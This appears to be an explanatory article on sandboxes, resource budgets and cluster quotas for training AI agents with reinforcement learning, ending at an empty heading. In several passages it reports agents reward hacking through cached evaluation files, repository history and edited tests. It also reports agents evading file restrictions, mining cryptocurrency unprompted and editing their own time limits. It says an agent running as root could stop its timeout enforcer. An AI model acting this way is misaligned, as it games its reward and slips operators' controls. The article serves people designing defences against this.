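# Sandboxes and resource budgets for agent rollouts in reinforcement learning

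## What a rollout does and what it can use up

Reinforcement learning trains a program by letting it act, scoring the result, and adjusting the program so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Developers now use it to train language models as agents, which carry out a task over many steps by running commands, editing files and reading the results. A large training job makes thousands of attempts at once, often on machines it shares with other jobs, and no person checks each command before it runs.

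Developers use sandboxes and budgets to keep this workable. A *sandbox* is a restricted computer environment where one attempt's commands run. A *budget* is the maximum amount of a resource (such as seconds, memory or actions) that an attempt, a training run or a team may use.

### Learning from several attempts at one task

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the basic loop. An agent chooses an action, and the environment returns a new state and a reward. The agent's rule for choosing actions, its *policy*, shifts towards actions that earned more reward. For a language-model agent, the policy is the model itself. A *rollout*, or episode, is one attempt at a task, from the first action to the final reward.

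*LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a training system from Huawei, defines a coding task as a problem statement, a ready-to-run repository (a project's code together with its history), and a *grader*, the program that tests the result. The grader returns 1 or 0 at the end of the rollout, and this is the only reward, even for a rollout of eighty steps.

On its own that number says little, since the task may have been easy. The training program therefore makes several attempts at the same task and rates each one against the rest of its group. In the formula that Du and colleagues use, the *advantage* of rollout i is

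A_i = (r_i − m) / (s + δ)

where r_i is its reward, m the average reward of the group, s the standard deviation, and δ a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose two of eight rollouts succeed. The average is 0.25, and each success gets an advantage of about +1.73 while each failure gets about −0.58. The update then makes the tokens (word fragments) that the model wrote in the successful rollouts more probable and those in the failed ones less so. The changed model goes on to make the next batch of attempts.

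If all eight rollouts fail, or all eight succeed, every advantage is zero and the group provides no learning signal. This is common. In one run that Du and colleagues report, 44.7% of groups had all-zero advantages in the first pass through the tasks and 51.4% did in the last.

The formula also lets a fault in one sandbox affect the other attempts. If one of the two successful rollouts hits a memory limit during grading and scores 0 for a correct solution, its advantage drops from +1.73 to about −0.38, so the update discourages a correct solution. The other success rises to about +2.65. Because one fault changes the advantages of all eight attempts, setting a resource limit is partly a decision about what the model learns.

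### One coding rollout from start to finish

*Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a sandbox service that Amazon runs for this kind of training. Each task there has a written issue, a repository at a fixed version, a set of tests, and a *task image*, which is a stored file system holding the software the task needs. A worker process takes the task and requests a sandbox. The service then starts a *container* from the image. A container is a set of processes that has its own view of files and network but shares the kernel (the core of the operating system) with everything else on the host machine. The worker receives the container once it passes a health check.

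The model and the sandbox then take turns. The model, which runs on GPUs outside the sandbox, writes some text and a command, such as one that searches the code or runs a test. A small program in the sandbox executes the command and returns the output, which the model reads before it writes again. Files and background processes survive between commands, so a package the model installs on its fifth turn is still there on its fiftieth. In sampled rollouts, the sandbox spent 74–91% of the time waiting for the model to generate its next action.

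When the model stops, the training program extracts a *patch*, the list of differences between the repository's original and current states. It starts a second sandbox from the same image, applies the patch there and runs the tests. Most of what the model did to the first sandbox, such as replacing a system program or leaving a stray process running, does not carry over. The patch can still contain files that interfere with the tests. An earlier agent at Amazon had used a test-configuration file to bypass them, and the training program now leaves such files out of the patch. After grading, it releases both sandboxes and sends the reward to the part of the system that updates the model.

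*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the most common arrangement as a fresh container for each rollout, started from a known image and destroyed at the end. *Let It Flow* (2025), a report on a training system at Alibaba, gives a practical reason for isolating each agent in its own sandbox. If the agent crashes, gets stuck or damages its files, the other tasks on the machine are not affected.

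Du and colleagues measured 3,699 rollouts, which took about 15 minutes on average, with 91% of that time spent on the back-and-forth between model and sandbox. Setup and grading are usually quick but occasionally very slow. The median grading took 4 seconds, while the slowest 1% took more than 15 minutes. A single time limit for the whole rollout works poorly with such variation, because a stuck grader can use up time meant for the model's work. Their system sets a separate limit for each stage.

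### What it consumes and what it can reach

A coding rollout draws on at least nine resources.

| Resource | What uses it up | What can happen without a cap |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Model turns, slow tests, a command waiting for input that never comes | The rollout keeps its sandbox and delays its group |
| CPU | Compiling, running tests | Neighbours on the same machine slow down |
| Memory | Large test suites, servers left running | The kernel kills processes, perhaps a neighbour's |
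| Disk | Installed packages, build files, logs | Other sandboxes on the machine cannot write |
| Processes | Parallel tests, a script that starts copies of itself | The machine cannot start new programs |
| Output | Commands that print a lot, or never stop printing | Log storage fills up |
| Actions | Every command and every edit | Rollouts wander on without progress |
| Model tokens | The model's own text, plus the output it has to read | GPU time goes to hopeless attempts |
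| Network requests | Package downloads, web pages | Shared servers slow down or refuse other jobs |

A sandbox uses almost no CPU between commands, but its memory and disk space stay occupied for as long as it exists. Resource use also changes as the model learns. In one run by Du and colleagues, the average rollout grew from 47 turns and 43,500 tokens to 83 turns and 90,900 tokens during training. A budget that was generous early in training may therefore cut off good attempts later.

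What a rollout can reach is separate from what it uses up, because reaching something may take almost no resources. If sandboxes share a disk, one attempt can read another's files. The grader or its reference answers may be in a readable folder. Passwords and access keys may be left in the environment, and other machines on the internal network may accept connections without authentication. Yan and colleagues found a case of this in their own service: in a live check, an unrelated container could run commands inside other jobs' sandboxes. The same access to a grading sandbox could have changed a reward.

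A sandbox without internet access can still be on a network with other people's systems, because coding tasks need packages. OpenAI disables internet access for some tasks, but at the time of an incident it later described, it let models install certain software through a package service hosted inside the company. It also intends its agents to stay isolated from one another in most training and evaluation settings.

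### Why exploration makes it worse

Ordinary software repeats itself, so an operator can watch it for a week and set limits based on what it does. A policy in training is less predictable, because the group comparison works only if the eight attempts differ. The training program therefore deliberately adds randomness when it samples the model's text, and some strange commands are expected as a result.

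Some commands are malformed. *Agent World Model* (2026) ends a rollout with a reward of −1 at the first tool call that breaks the required format, which discourages the error and saves the computation the remaining steps would have used. A well-formed command can also do serious damage. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) report in *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* that an agent searched every file from the root directory down for a piece of text. The search reached a special file that exposes kernel data, triggered a bug and crashed the kernel. Containers on the same machine share a kernel, so such a crash stops the other containers too.

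The policy's behavior can also change in the middle of a run. Du and colleagues report a training run that collapsed without any change to the configuration. The average number of turns fell from 19 to about one, while the tokens per turn more than tripled, because the model had stopped issuing commands and was writing them out as prose.

Developers usually run a *sweep*, a set of training runs that differ in settings such as the learning rate or the reward, to see which settings work best. This multiplies the number of rollouts. The largest of four campaigns at Amazon used 720,332 sandboxes for rollouts and another 1.15 million for grading, across 39 runs in 83 hours. A planned extension to it had 48 training configurations. A mistake that occurs in one rollout out of a thousand would occur about 720 times in a campaign of that size.

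### Three levels of limit

The lowest-level limits apply to a single command or rollout. Yan and colleagues normally give each sandbox 2 virtual CPUs and 8 GiB of memory, let the tests run for up to 1,800 seconds, and in most runs allow the rollout 16,384 tokens after the prompt. A sample request in DeepSeek's system specifies four CPU cores, 4 GiB of memory, and an idle timeout of 300 seconds, and allows downloads from the main Python package index but not from its JavaScript counterpart. Commands and rollouts need separate limits because the system can kill a command that runs too long and let the model try something else, but when the rollout's own budget runs out, the attempt ends whether or not the task is finished. This is called *truncation*. Most of these limits are *hard limits*, which stop the program or refuse the request, while a *soft limit* only slows the program down or triggers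 a warning.

For a whole training run, the usual control is a *concurrency limit*, the maximum number of rollouts or sandboxes that may be live at once. Several of Amazon's experiments kept 64 or 128 rollouts in progress per run. Its service can also cap the size of a run's sandbox pool and limit how fast new sandboxes are created. However, when the pool returns an error other than a timeout, workers bypass the cap by creating a sandbox directly. This happened in 4.3% of gradings in one experiment.

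A cluster can fail even when every rollout and every run stays within its limits. The runs in Amazon's largest campaign needed up to 1,728 rollouts in progress at once. At the standard sandbox size, these reserve 13.5 TiB of memory in total, before any grading. One of the machine types in that cluster holds 21 such sandboxes, so the rollouts would fill 83 machines. Requests for new sandboxes also add up across runs. When two runs in another campaign started together, requests reached 132 in one second, against an average of 1.8 per second. Each run controls only its own request rate, and Yan and colleagues state that no budget in their service covers more than one job.

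DeepSeek's system does have limits at the cluster level. Huang and colleagues describe *quotas*, which cap the total resources a project may hold at one time. A project can give part of its quota to a subproject, whose quota can never exceed its parent's. Each machine then applies *admission control*, checking its current capacity before it accepts a sandbox and refusing if there is no room. A single job may request up to 32,000 sandboxes, and the central scheduler uses cluster data that it refreshes only periodically, so the final capacity check happens on the machine.

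### Accidents and shortcuts

The kernel crash was an accident, and so was a case in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), which tested agents outside training. An agent given a short monitoring job started two background scripts that looped with no stopping condition. Budgets work well against accidents like these. A sandbox with a fixed lifetime stops such scripts when it expires, even if the operator did not foresee them.

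Budgets do much less to prevent behaviour that earns reward by an unintended route. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports that agents scored 100% on all six test suites after finding cached evaluation files in their working directory. With the files gone and the agents' file tools removed, scores on the same suites ranged from 35.3% to 88.9%. A budget would probably not have caught this, because reading a file takes milliseconds and hardly any memory. A tighter budget might even favour cheating, since honest work takes more time and memory.

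Training also treats crashes and shortcuts differently. A rollout that crashes its sandbox usually gets no reward, so it either has no effect on the update or becomes less likely. A shortcut that works gets a reward of 1, has a positive advantage whenever another attempt in its group fails, and becomes more likely next time. Before adding defences, Du and colleagues found that agents read the repository's history, which may contain the official fix, at rates between 4.6% and 20.5%, and edited test files at rates between 2.4% and 19.4%. Their system now hides the history while the agent works and withholds the tests until grading.

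Accidents and shortcuts are not always easy to tell apart. After DeepSeek restricted which files agents could read, one agent tried to read protected contents by swapping the stored data of two files. The attempt corrupted the file system and forced it to shut down. Some behaviour is neither an accident nor a shortcut. *Let It Flow* reports that agents in training mined cryptocurrency, though they had not been told to and their tasks did not require it.

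## Limits on time, memory, processes and output for untrusted programs, up to 2024

Programming contests ran untrusted code automatically long before language models wrote code. At the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for secondary-school students, contestants submit source code to a program called a *judge*, which compiles it, runs it on secret inputs within a time and memory limit, and checks the output. A grader in reinforcement learning does nearly the same job, and judges needed most of the limits that agent sandboxes use today.

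### How contestants broke the judges

In *Security of Programming Contest Systems* (2006), Forišek catalogued attacks on judging systems and tried almost all of them on test installations. A program could fill the disk by writing a huge file. It could start a child process, which some judging systems did not time, and sleep until the child had finished the work. It could also block the system without using processor time by waiting forever for something unavailable. One contestant's program produced no answer but replaced the system's file-comparison tool with a fake that reported no differences and then deleted itself.

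One contestant submitted a legitimate program that took about 90 seconds to compile, after which the IOI set a time limit on compiling. According to Mareš, in *Security of Grading Systems* (2021), programs that exhaust a judge's resources are rare at on-site contests and usually come from mistakes. He also shows that the compiler needs limits as much as the program it produces, because one line of C can make it read a special Linux file that never ends and fill its memory looking for the end of the first line. Agent rollouts have the same weakness, since installing a package or building a project can use a lot of resources before any test starts.

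Early judges mostly worked by tracing *system calls*, the requests a program makes to the kernel to open a file, start a process or obtain memory. The kernel paused the program at each call while a monitor checked it. This was slow. In a test from *A New Contest Sandbox* (Mareš and Blackham, 2012), a program that made a million system calls took 3.56 seconds without a sandbox and 9.26 seconds with tracing. Tracing was also unsafe for programs with several threads, which run at the same time and share memory. One thread could ask to open a harmless file, and once the monitor had approved the name, another thread could overwrite it with the name of a secret file. Judges could not simply ban threads, because languages such as Java start several of their own.

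Mareš and Blackham replaced tracing with a sandbox called Isolate, which added no measurable delay in the same test. It uses two features of the Linux kernel that containers also rely on. *Namespaces* restrict what a program can see, such as other processes, files and network devices. *Control groups* measure and limit the resources a set of processes uses. The IOI was running Isolate by 2013.

### Processor time and elapsed time

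A judge needs to limit both CPU time and elapsed time. *CPU time* counts only the periods when a processor is executing the program, while *elapsed time*, or wall-clock time, runs from start to finish. An endless loop uses up CPU time, but a program that sleeps or waits for input uses almost none, so only an elapsed-time limit stops it. An elapsed-time limit alone would be unfair, because a correct solution could fail when another program is using the same processor. In an example from UT Austin's course slides *Sandbox mechanics*, a job has used only 5 seconds of CPU time after 10 seconds have passed. CPU time can also exceed elapsed time when a program runs in parallel, since four busy processes can use 40 seconds of CPU time in 10 seconds.

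In the manual for Isolate, Mareš and Blackham recommend CPU time as the main limit, with a much higher elapsed-time limit to stop programs that sleep. Isolate can also let a program run slightly past its CPU limit so the judge can report how long it took.

Measuring CPU time was once unreliable. Older Linux kernels checked at each tick of the system clock which process was running and counted the whole tick as that process's CPU time. A program that slept at every tick could run most of the time and still be recorded as using almost no CPU time. Mareš recounts that Linux fixed this in 2007 by reading a precise clock whenever the processor switches to another process.

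Whether a command exceeds an elapsed-time limit depends partly on the machine running it. In *SWE-MiniSandbox*, Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a coding model twice from the same starting point, once in containers and once in a lighter sandbox built on namespaces. Each setup had 32 processor cores and allowed each command up to 60 seconds. The average rollout hit that limit 0.83 times in the containers and 0.34 times in the lighter sandbox. Some of the gap may come from the two models learning to run different commands. Still, the average container rollout spent 252 seconds on its task, out of a maximum of 300, and timeouts took up about 50 of those seconds. The trained models performed almost equally, solving 16.4% and 16.8% of the 500 real software tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

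### Limits on one process and limits on a group

The older Linux mechanism limits individual processes. It gives each resource a soft and a hard limit. The Linux manual page *getrlimit(2)* defines the soft limit as the value the kernel enforces and the hard limit as the highest value to which the process may raise the soft limit. An ordinary process can lower its hard limit but cannot raise it again. When a process reaches its soft limit on CPU time, the kernel sends it a signal that normally ends it. If the program catches the signal and continues, the kernel repeats the signal every second and kills the process at the hard limit. A memory request that would exceed the limit fails, and a program that does not handle the failure usually crashes.

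Per-process limits do not cap a program's total use, because each child process inherits its parent's limits but starts its own count. A program limited to 10 seconds of CPU time and 1 GiB of memory can start eight children that use 80 seconds and 8 GiB between them. Linux also has a limit on the number of processes per user, but the kernel does not enforce it for root, the administrator account. Amazon's Sandman runs the model's commands as root, according to Yan and colleagues, so that limit would have no effect there.

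Control groups close the gap because every new process joins its parent's group, and the kernel counts the resource use of all processes in the group together. An administrator sets the limits by writing numbers into special files. The Linux kernel document *Control Group v2* defines what each file does. The table lists these limits alongside the older ones.

| Limit | What it counts | What happens at the limit |
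|---|---|---|
| CPU time per process | One process | Warning signals, then the kernel kills the process |
| Address space per process | Memory one process has reserved | Further requests for memory fail |
| `cpu.max` | The group's CPU time in each short period | The group waits for the next period |
| `memory.high` | The group's memory | The processes slow down and the kernel takes memory back |
| `memory.max` | The group's memory | The kernel takes memory back, then kills processes |
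| `pids.max` | The group's processes and threads | New ones fail to start |
| File size | Each file separately | A signal ends the program, or the write fails |
| Disk quota | All files of the sandbox's user | Writes fail |
| `io.max` | Speed of disk reads and writes | Reads and writes wait |

The Linux setting `cpu.max` limits how fast a control group uses CPU time, but not how much it uses in total. It takes an allowance and a period, both in microseconds. "100000 100000" allows 100 milliseconds of CPU time every 100 milliseconds, or one full processor. "50000 100000" allows half a processor, and "200000 100000" allows two. With an allowance of one processor on a four-core machine, four busy processes run for about 25 milliseconds of each period and are paused for the other 75. They receive no error, so the program just seems slow. A test suite that keeps four processors busy for 20 seconds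 needs at least 80 seconds on one, so a 60-second command limit would cut it off. To cap total CPU time, a supervising program has to read the group's running total and kill the processes itself, as Isolate does.

Suppose a sandbox has `memory.high` set to 6 GiB and `memory.max` set to 8 GiB. Above 6 GiB, the kernel slows the processes down and reclaims memory, for example by dropping cached copies of files. It never kills a process for exceeding `memory.high`, and in extreme cases usage keeps rising. `memory.high` is meant for services with a monitor outside the control group, which can notice the slowdown and either grant more memory or end the job. Without a monitor, a program may run very slowly until it reaches its time limit.

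At 8 GiB the kernel tries to reclaim memory again. If that fails, it starts the *out-of-memory killer*, which by default kills one process in the group and leaves the others running. If the killed process is a worker in a test run, the other workers may wait for it forever or report a failed test. Setting `memory.oom.group` makes the kernel kill the whole group, which leaves a clearer result. The kernel also counts out-of-memory kills in `memory.events`. A grader that reads this file can distinguish a memory failure from a wrong answer, and the training program can then discard the attempt instead of scoring it 0.

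These limits do not cover data that the kernel has moved to *swap*, which is disk space used as extra memory. Mareš and Blackham recommend turning swap off completely. Choosing the right memory limit is a separate problem that requires measuring how much memory agents use.

A process limit guards against a *fork bomb*, a program that keeps starting copies of itself. If every process starts one copy in each round, a single process becomes 128 after seven rounds. The copies are small, so they can use up the available process IDs before they reach a memory limit. The UT Austin slides set `pids.max` to 128, so the kernel refuses to start more processes once there are 128. The existing copies keep running and trying to start more, so a time limit still has to end them. Threads also count towards the total, so a heavily parallel test suite can reach a low limit even when its code is correct.

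A file-size limit alone does little to limit total disk use, because a program can write many files just below it. Mareš recommends a disk quota for the user account the sandbox runs under. Isolate's quota covers both the space used and the number of files. `io.max` limits only I/O speed, so a program held to 2 MiB per second can still write about 180 GB in a day.

### Output that is too long to keep

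A contest program usually writes its answer to a file, so the disk quota also limits its output. An agent's command normally prints to a *pipe* instead, a small kernel buffer that another program reads from, because the model needs the text for its next step. A test suite with detailed logging can print 50 MB, roughly 12 million tokens, which is far more than a model can use.

The program that reads a command's output through a pipe should keep a limited amount, then read and discard the rest. If it stops reading at the cap, the pipe's buffer fills up (64 KiB by default on Linux). The command then blocks when it next tries to print and hangs until the timeout. If the reader closes the pipe, the kernel sends the command a signal that normally kills it. In both cases, tests that would have passed fail because they printed too much. Keeping all the output avoids this but lets the reader's own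 memory use grow without limit. Execd, the small program that runs commands inside Sandman's sandboxes, keeps reading after a timeout and caps how much it retains.

The part of the output worth keeping depends on the command. A compiler's first error often explains the later ones, while a test run usually prints its summary at the end. The program reading the output can keep both by storing the first 8 KB and holding the latest 8 KB in a buffer that overwrites its oldest text. This takes 16 KB of memory however much the command prints. A command that never stops printing still needs a time limit, because reading and discarding its output would otherwise go on forever.

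The output also has to indicate that text is missing. A line such as "49,984,000 bytes omitted" between the two parts is enough. Without it, a model that searches the code for a function and doesn't find it in the results may conclude that the function does not exist, instead of searching more narrowly or saving the output to a file and reading the part it needs.

Truncation can also damage files. If an editing tool writes back only the part that the model saw, the rest of the file is lost. An early version of execd read at most 2,000 lines of a file. Amazon's editing tool now reads the whole file, even when the model sees a shortened view, and checks its length and *hash* (a short fingerprint of the contents) before writing.

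Truncation must never remove the *exit status*, the number that shows whether a command succeeded. In the version of execd that Amazon used for its large training campaigns, a status message that arrived in two pieces could make a failed command look successful. Yan and colleagues could not tell from their records how often this happened. The current version accepts a status only from a complete message.

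### Killing everything a command started

When a command runs out of time, killing only the process that the supervisor launched is not enough. For example, the model might run a script that starts a test runner, which starts four workers. If the supervisor kills only the script, the test runner and its workers can keep using CPU time and memory, and they may change files while the model is making its next edit. They also hold the output pipe open, so a reader that waits for the end of the output may wait until they exit.

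Linux can place a command and its children in a *process group* and kill them all with one request. Execd does this after a timeout. Amazon's service does not automatically retry a command after a timeout, because the first attempt may have done part of the work and a second could repeat it.

A process can leave its process group, as background servers often do, so killing the group can miss some processes. Leaving a control group is harder. Writing "1" to a control group's `cgroup.kill` file kills every process in it, including any that start during the kill. Isolate gets a similar result from its process namespace, because the kernel terminates all the other processes in a namespace when the first one ends. Mareš and Blackham consider it almost impossible to reliably stop a hostile program and all its children without such a namespace.

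Killing every process a program started suits a judge, which doesn't need them afterwards. An agent, however, may still need a web server it started in an earlier turn for testing. Killing only the timed-out command's process group leaves a server in a separate group running, and removing the whole sandbox at the end of the rollout cleans up whatever is left.

### From contest programs to Codex

In 2021 OpenAI applied the contest method to programs written by a language model. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen et al., 2021) introduced Codex, a model trained on public code, and HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems with tests. To estimate how often the model succeeds, OpenAI generated 200 programs per problem and ran all 32,800, none of which a person had checked.

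Chen and colleagues ran untrusted programs in gVisor, a container system that handles most system calls itself, which protects the host better than an ordinary container does. Firewall rules blocked all network connections except those needed to control the experiment. They took these precautions partly because some public code is malicious, and a model trained on it might reproduce it.

The test program that OpenAI released gives each generated program three seconds by default. Even if all 32,800 programs looped forever, running them one after another would take about 27 hours. Three seconds is usually plenty for HumanEval, whose problems ask for small functions. The limit also fails correct but very slow solutions, as programming contests do on purpose. The test program runs each generated program in a separate process and disables some dangerous Python functions, but OpenAI warned that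 this was not a security sandbox. OpenAI commented out the line that executes the generated programs so that users would read the warning before enabling it.

Each program Codex generated ran once and received a verdict, much like a contest entry. Codex could not revise the code and try again after a timeout.

### The AI Scientist and its time limit

*The AI Scientist* (Lu et al., August 2024) described an agent from the Tokyo company Sakana AI that proposed machine-learning experiments, wrote and ran the code, and drafted papers about the results. The agent could revise an experiment's code after a failed run, and the system had very little sandboxing.

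Lu and colleagues report that in some cases, when an experiment exceeded its time limit, the agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. In one run, it wrote code that relaunched the experiment from within itself, and the number of Python processes grew until a person stepped in. In another, it changed the code to save a *checkpoint*, a stored copy of the model being trained, after every update step, and the checkpoints took up nearly a terabyte.

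The relaunching and the checkpoints look like ordinary programming mistakes, similar to ones contest judges had dealt with for years. A process limit would have stopped the first, and a disk quota would have stopped the second long before it reached a terabyte. The attempt to extend the time limit matters more for agent training because the agent was responding to the limit. When an agent's job is to get a failing run to finish, raising the time limit in the code is often the easiest fix, and training that rewarded finished runs would also reward that edit. Lu and colleagues recommended running the system in a container with restricted internet access and a cap on storage.

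A limit must be set where the agent cannot edit it. An agent can change a time limit written in the experiment's own code, but a supervisor outside the sandbox can end the run whatever the code contains. Kernel limits also depend on what the sandbox can access. A privileged process can raise its own hard limits, and a sandbox that can write to its control group's files can change the limits set there. The UT Austin slides warn against giving a job access to the control socket of Docker, a widely used container program, because the job could then start new workloads on the host, outside its own limits.

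The model could presumably disable Sandman's command timeout by stopping execd, the program that enforces it. Execd's program file is read-only, so the model cannot change it, but the model's commands run as root in the same container as execd. The container's memory and CPU limits do not depend on execd, and the training job can delete the container from outside.

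## Quotas and queues for many experiments on one cluster, from batch schedulers to nested quotas

Kernel limits stop one program from exhausting a machine, but a full cluster also needs a way to choose whose programs run. Universities and laboratories with shared computers had this problem long before anyone trained agents. They handled it with *batch schedulers*, programs that keep submitted jobs in a queue and start each one when enough machines are free.

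### Caps and fair share in Slurm

Slurm is an open-source batch scheduler common at universities and research laboratories. An administrator can attach limits to a user, to an account (usually a research group) or to the whole cluster. According to Slurm's *Resource Limits*, a group that reaches its cap on running jobs, or on the CPUs, memory or GPUs those jobs hold, can still submit jobs, but they wait in the queue. If the group reaches a cap on submitted jobs, Slurm rejects new submissions until earlier jobs finish. Slurm also rejects jobs whose requested running time exceeds the maximum.

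The harshest limit covers a resource multiplied by time, such as CPU-minutes. When a group reaches the limit, Slurm kills all the group's running jobs that use that resource and starts no others, so a training run can lose hours of work. In an optional "safe" mode, Slurm starts a job only if the remaining quota is enough for the job to finish.

A user's jobs also count towards the account's caps. If the account is capped at 500 CPUs, ten users with caps of 100 each can hold only 500 in total. Slurm does not count rollouts. A training run that starts 1,000 sandboxes on machines it already holds is still one job, so only the caps on CPUs and memory limit it.

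Caps do not determine which waiting job starts next. For that, Slurm's *Multifactor Priority Plugin* computes a weighted sum for each job:

priority = (w_age × age) + (w_share × fair share) + (w_size × size) + …

Each factor lies between 0 and 1. The *fair share* factor compares an account's promised portion of the cluster with what its jobs have recently used. In a sample configuration, fair share has a weight of 10,000 and age a weight of 1,000, so even the longest wait adds no more priority than a fair-share lead of 0.1. Past use decays with a half-life of seven days by default, so 1,000 CPU-hours from four weeks ago count as about 63. When an account has used more than its portion, its jobs move back in the queue but still run when machines would otherwise be idle.

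By default, this accounting covers only CPU time, which works poorly for sandboxes. On one Amazon machine type, Yan and colleagues have enough CPU for 46 standard sandboxes but enough memory for only 21. Those 21 reserve 42 of the machine's 96 virtual CPUs, so CPU-only accounting would charge a team for 44% of the machine even though it has no memory left for another sandbox. Slurm can instead charge for whichever weighted resource is largest.

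### Quota and priority in Google's Borg

*Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* (Verma, Pedrosa and colleagues, 2015) describes a system that uses quotas to decide which jobs to accept and *priorities* to decide which accepted jobs get machines. Each quota covers amounts of CPU, memory and disk at one priority for a set period, for example 20 TiB of memory at production priority until the end of July. Borg immediately rejects a job that exceeds the quota.

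Google limits production quota to what the machines in a cluster can supply, so a production job within its quota should normally run. Every user has unlimited quota at the lowest priority. Borg accepts those jobs, but they may wait a long time for resources.

If there is no room for a high-priority task, Borg *preempts* lower-priority tasks, killing them from the lowest priority up and returning them to the queue. A task can be set to receive a warning so that it has time to save its work, but in practice the warning arrives about 80% of the time. Preemption can cascade when an evicted task displaces one of slightly lower priority, which then displaces another. Borg prevents most cascades by not letting production tasks preempt one another.

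### Refusing in Kubernetes, waiting in Kueue

Kubernetes, an open-source system that runs containers across a cluster, starts them in units called *pods*. Amazon's Sandman creates each of its sandboxes as one pod. Administrators give each team a *namespace*, a named section of the cluster, and attach a ResourceQuota to it. Kubernetes' *Policies* explains that a request over the quota fails with an error, while pods already running continue, even if an administrator lowers the quota below their current use.

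A quota can also cap the number of pods. Every pod needs a network address, so many small pods can use up the supply while CPU and memory remain free. Yan and colleagues stopped a scale-up test at 12,000 sandboxes to keep addresses in reserve.

These quotas are fixed amounts that don't change with the cluster's size. If the teams' quotas add up to more than the cluster has, pods get room first come, first served, so a team can be within its quota and still find no room. Amazon's training jobs had a related problem when their settings restricted them to 115 machines that other jobs had already filled.

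Kubernetes does not keep a pod request it has refused, so the training program has to send it again. Sandman retries a request up to 30 times if the cluster refuses it because requests are arriving too fast. Its retry rule does not cover quota refusals, which carry a different error code.

Kueue adds the missing queue. In Kueue's *Cluster Queue*, a job waits until its team's queue has enough free quota, and teams in the same *cohort* can borrow from one another. If team A has a quota of 9 CPUs and team B has 12, A can use all 21 while B runs nothing. With a borrowing limit of 1 CPU, A could use only 10. If B submits work while A is borrowing, Kueue admits B's jobs before any new ones from A, but by default B's jobs still wait for A's running jobs to finish.

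An administrator can let B reclaim its quota by evicting other jobs. Kueue's *Preemption* describes how Kueue chooses them. Kueue starts with jobs in queues that are borrowing quota, then favors those with the lowest priority, then those that started most recently. Before evicting anything, it rechecks the list and removes every job it doesn't need to evict.

By default, Kueue lets a small job pass a larger one that does not yet fit, so a sweep that needs a lot of capacity at once may wait while small jobs keep taking the free space. The strict alternative makes later jobs wait behind the sweep, even if they would fit.

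| System | Refuses | Delays | Evicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slurm | Submissions over the submission cap, jobs that ask for too much time | Jobs over the caps on running jobs or resources in use | Jobs whose group has spent its allowance; lower-priority jobs, if preemption is on |
| Borg | Jobs without enough quota at their priority | Accepted jobs that do not fit yet | Lower-priority tasks |
| Kubernetes ResourceQuota | Pods over the quota | None | None |
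| Kueue | None for lack of free quota | Jobs until quota is free | Borrowers or lower-priority jobs, if preemption is on |

### Dividing a sweep's budget by successive halving

A quota caps the resources a sweep may hold at one time, but the researcher still has to divide them among settings, most of which will turn out to be poor. Jamieson and Talwalkar adapted a method called *successive halving* to this problem in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (2015). The method gives every setting the same small budget, compares the results, drops the worse half and repeats until one setting remains. *Hyperband* (2016) by default keeps only the best third each round.

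Starting with 27 settings and keeping a third of them after each round takes the following amounts of compute, where a unit could be, for example, ten model updates.

| Round | Settings | Units each | Units in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 1 | 27 |
| 2 | 9 | 3 | 27 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| 4 | 1 | 27 | 27 |

The sweep uses 108 units, while running all 27 settings in full would use 27 × 27 = 729. If the surviving runs continue from saved checkpoints instead of starting again, the total drops to 27 + 18 + 18 + 18 = 81.

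The method works when early results predict late ones. Suppose setting A solves 20% of the test tasks after one unit and 30% after 27 units, while setting B, with a lower learning rate, goes from 12% to 45%. If nine settings score above 12% in the first round, B is permanently eliminated. One unlucky evaluation can also eliminate a good setting, because the standard error of a score near 20% on 64 test tasks is about five percentage points.

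If a unit is an hour of sandbox time, a setting that encourages long rollouts completes fewer updates in each round and so appears to improve slowly at first. Counting updates instead avoids this, but then some settings use more sandbox time than others. A setting in which the model finds a shortcut to reward early is likely to be kept in every round, because the method compares settings only by score.

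Hyperband guards against slow starters by running several groups, called brackets, some of which cut later. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) sets out the rule. If the largest budget is R = 3^S units, bracket s starts with

n_s = ⌈(S + 1) × 3^s / (s + 1)⌉

settings at R / 3^s units each, for every s from 0 to S. With R = 27, so that S = 3, one bracket is the table above. The others start with 12 settings at 3 units, 6 at 9 units and 4 at the full 27. All four brackets together cost 423 units and try 49 settings. A slow starter is safe only in the bracket that runs four settings in full, and Hyperband assigns settings to brackets at random. *DEHB* (2021) points out another weakness: Hyperband does not use earlier results to choose new settings, so in long searches other methods can overtake it.

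Successive halving also reduces the number of sandboxes a sweep needs from round to round. If each run keeps 64 rollouts in progress, the first round uses 1,728 sandboxes and the last uses 64. If runs resume from checkpoints, the four rounds take 1, 2, 6 and 18 units of time. If the sweep held a quota large enough for the first round until the last one ended, an average of 89% of that quota would be idle.

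### Nested quotas in DeepSeek's DSec

Whoever runs such a sweep needs to move resources from abandoned settings to those still running without asking an administrator each time. DeepSeek's sandbox platform, DSec, which Huang and colleagues described in September 2026, allows this by nesting projects. Cloud platforms commonly offer one or two levels of project, while DSec permits more. Anyone with the right permission can split off part of a quota and appoint others to manage it, but they cannot grant permissions they don't have.

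People and agents follow the same rules and use the same programming interface. For example, a program running a sweep with a quota of 1,024 sandboxes could create a subproject with 128 sandboxes for each of eight settings. If it later dropped four settings, it could raise the quotas of the other four to 256. An agent working on one of the remaining settings could then reserve 16 of that setting's 256 sandboxes for building new task environments, a job that DeepSeek already gives to agents.

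A parent project's quota limits an agent that can create subprojects only if the platform counts each sandbox against its own project and every project above it. Otherwise, the agent could create ten subprojects, each with a quota as large as the parent's, and hold ten times the parent's quota. Limits on single processes have the same gap. Even with correct counting, an agent can waste all the resources it has received.

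### A worked sweep

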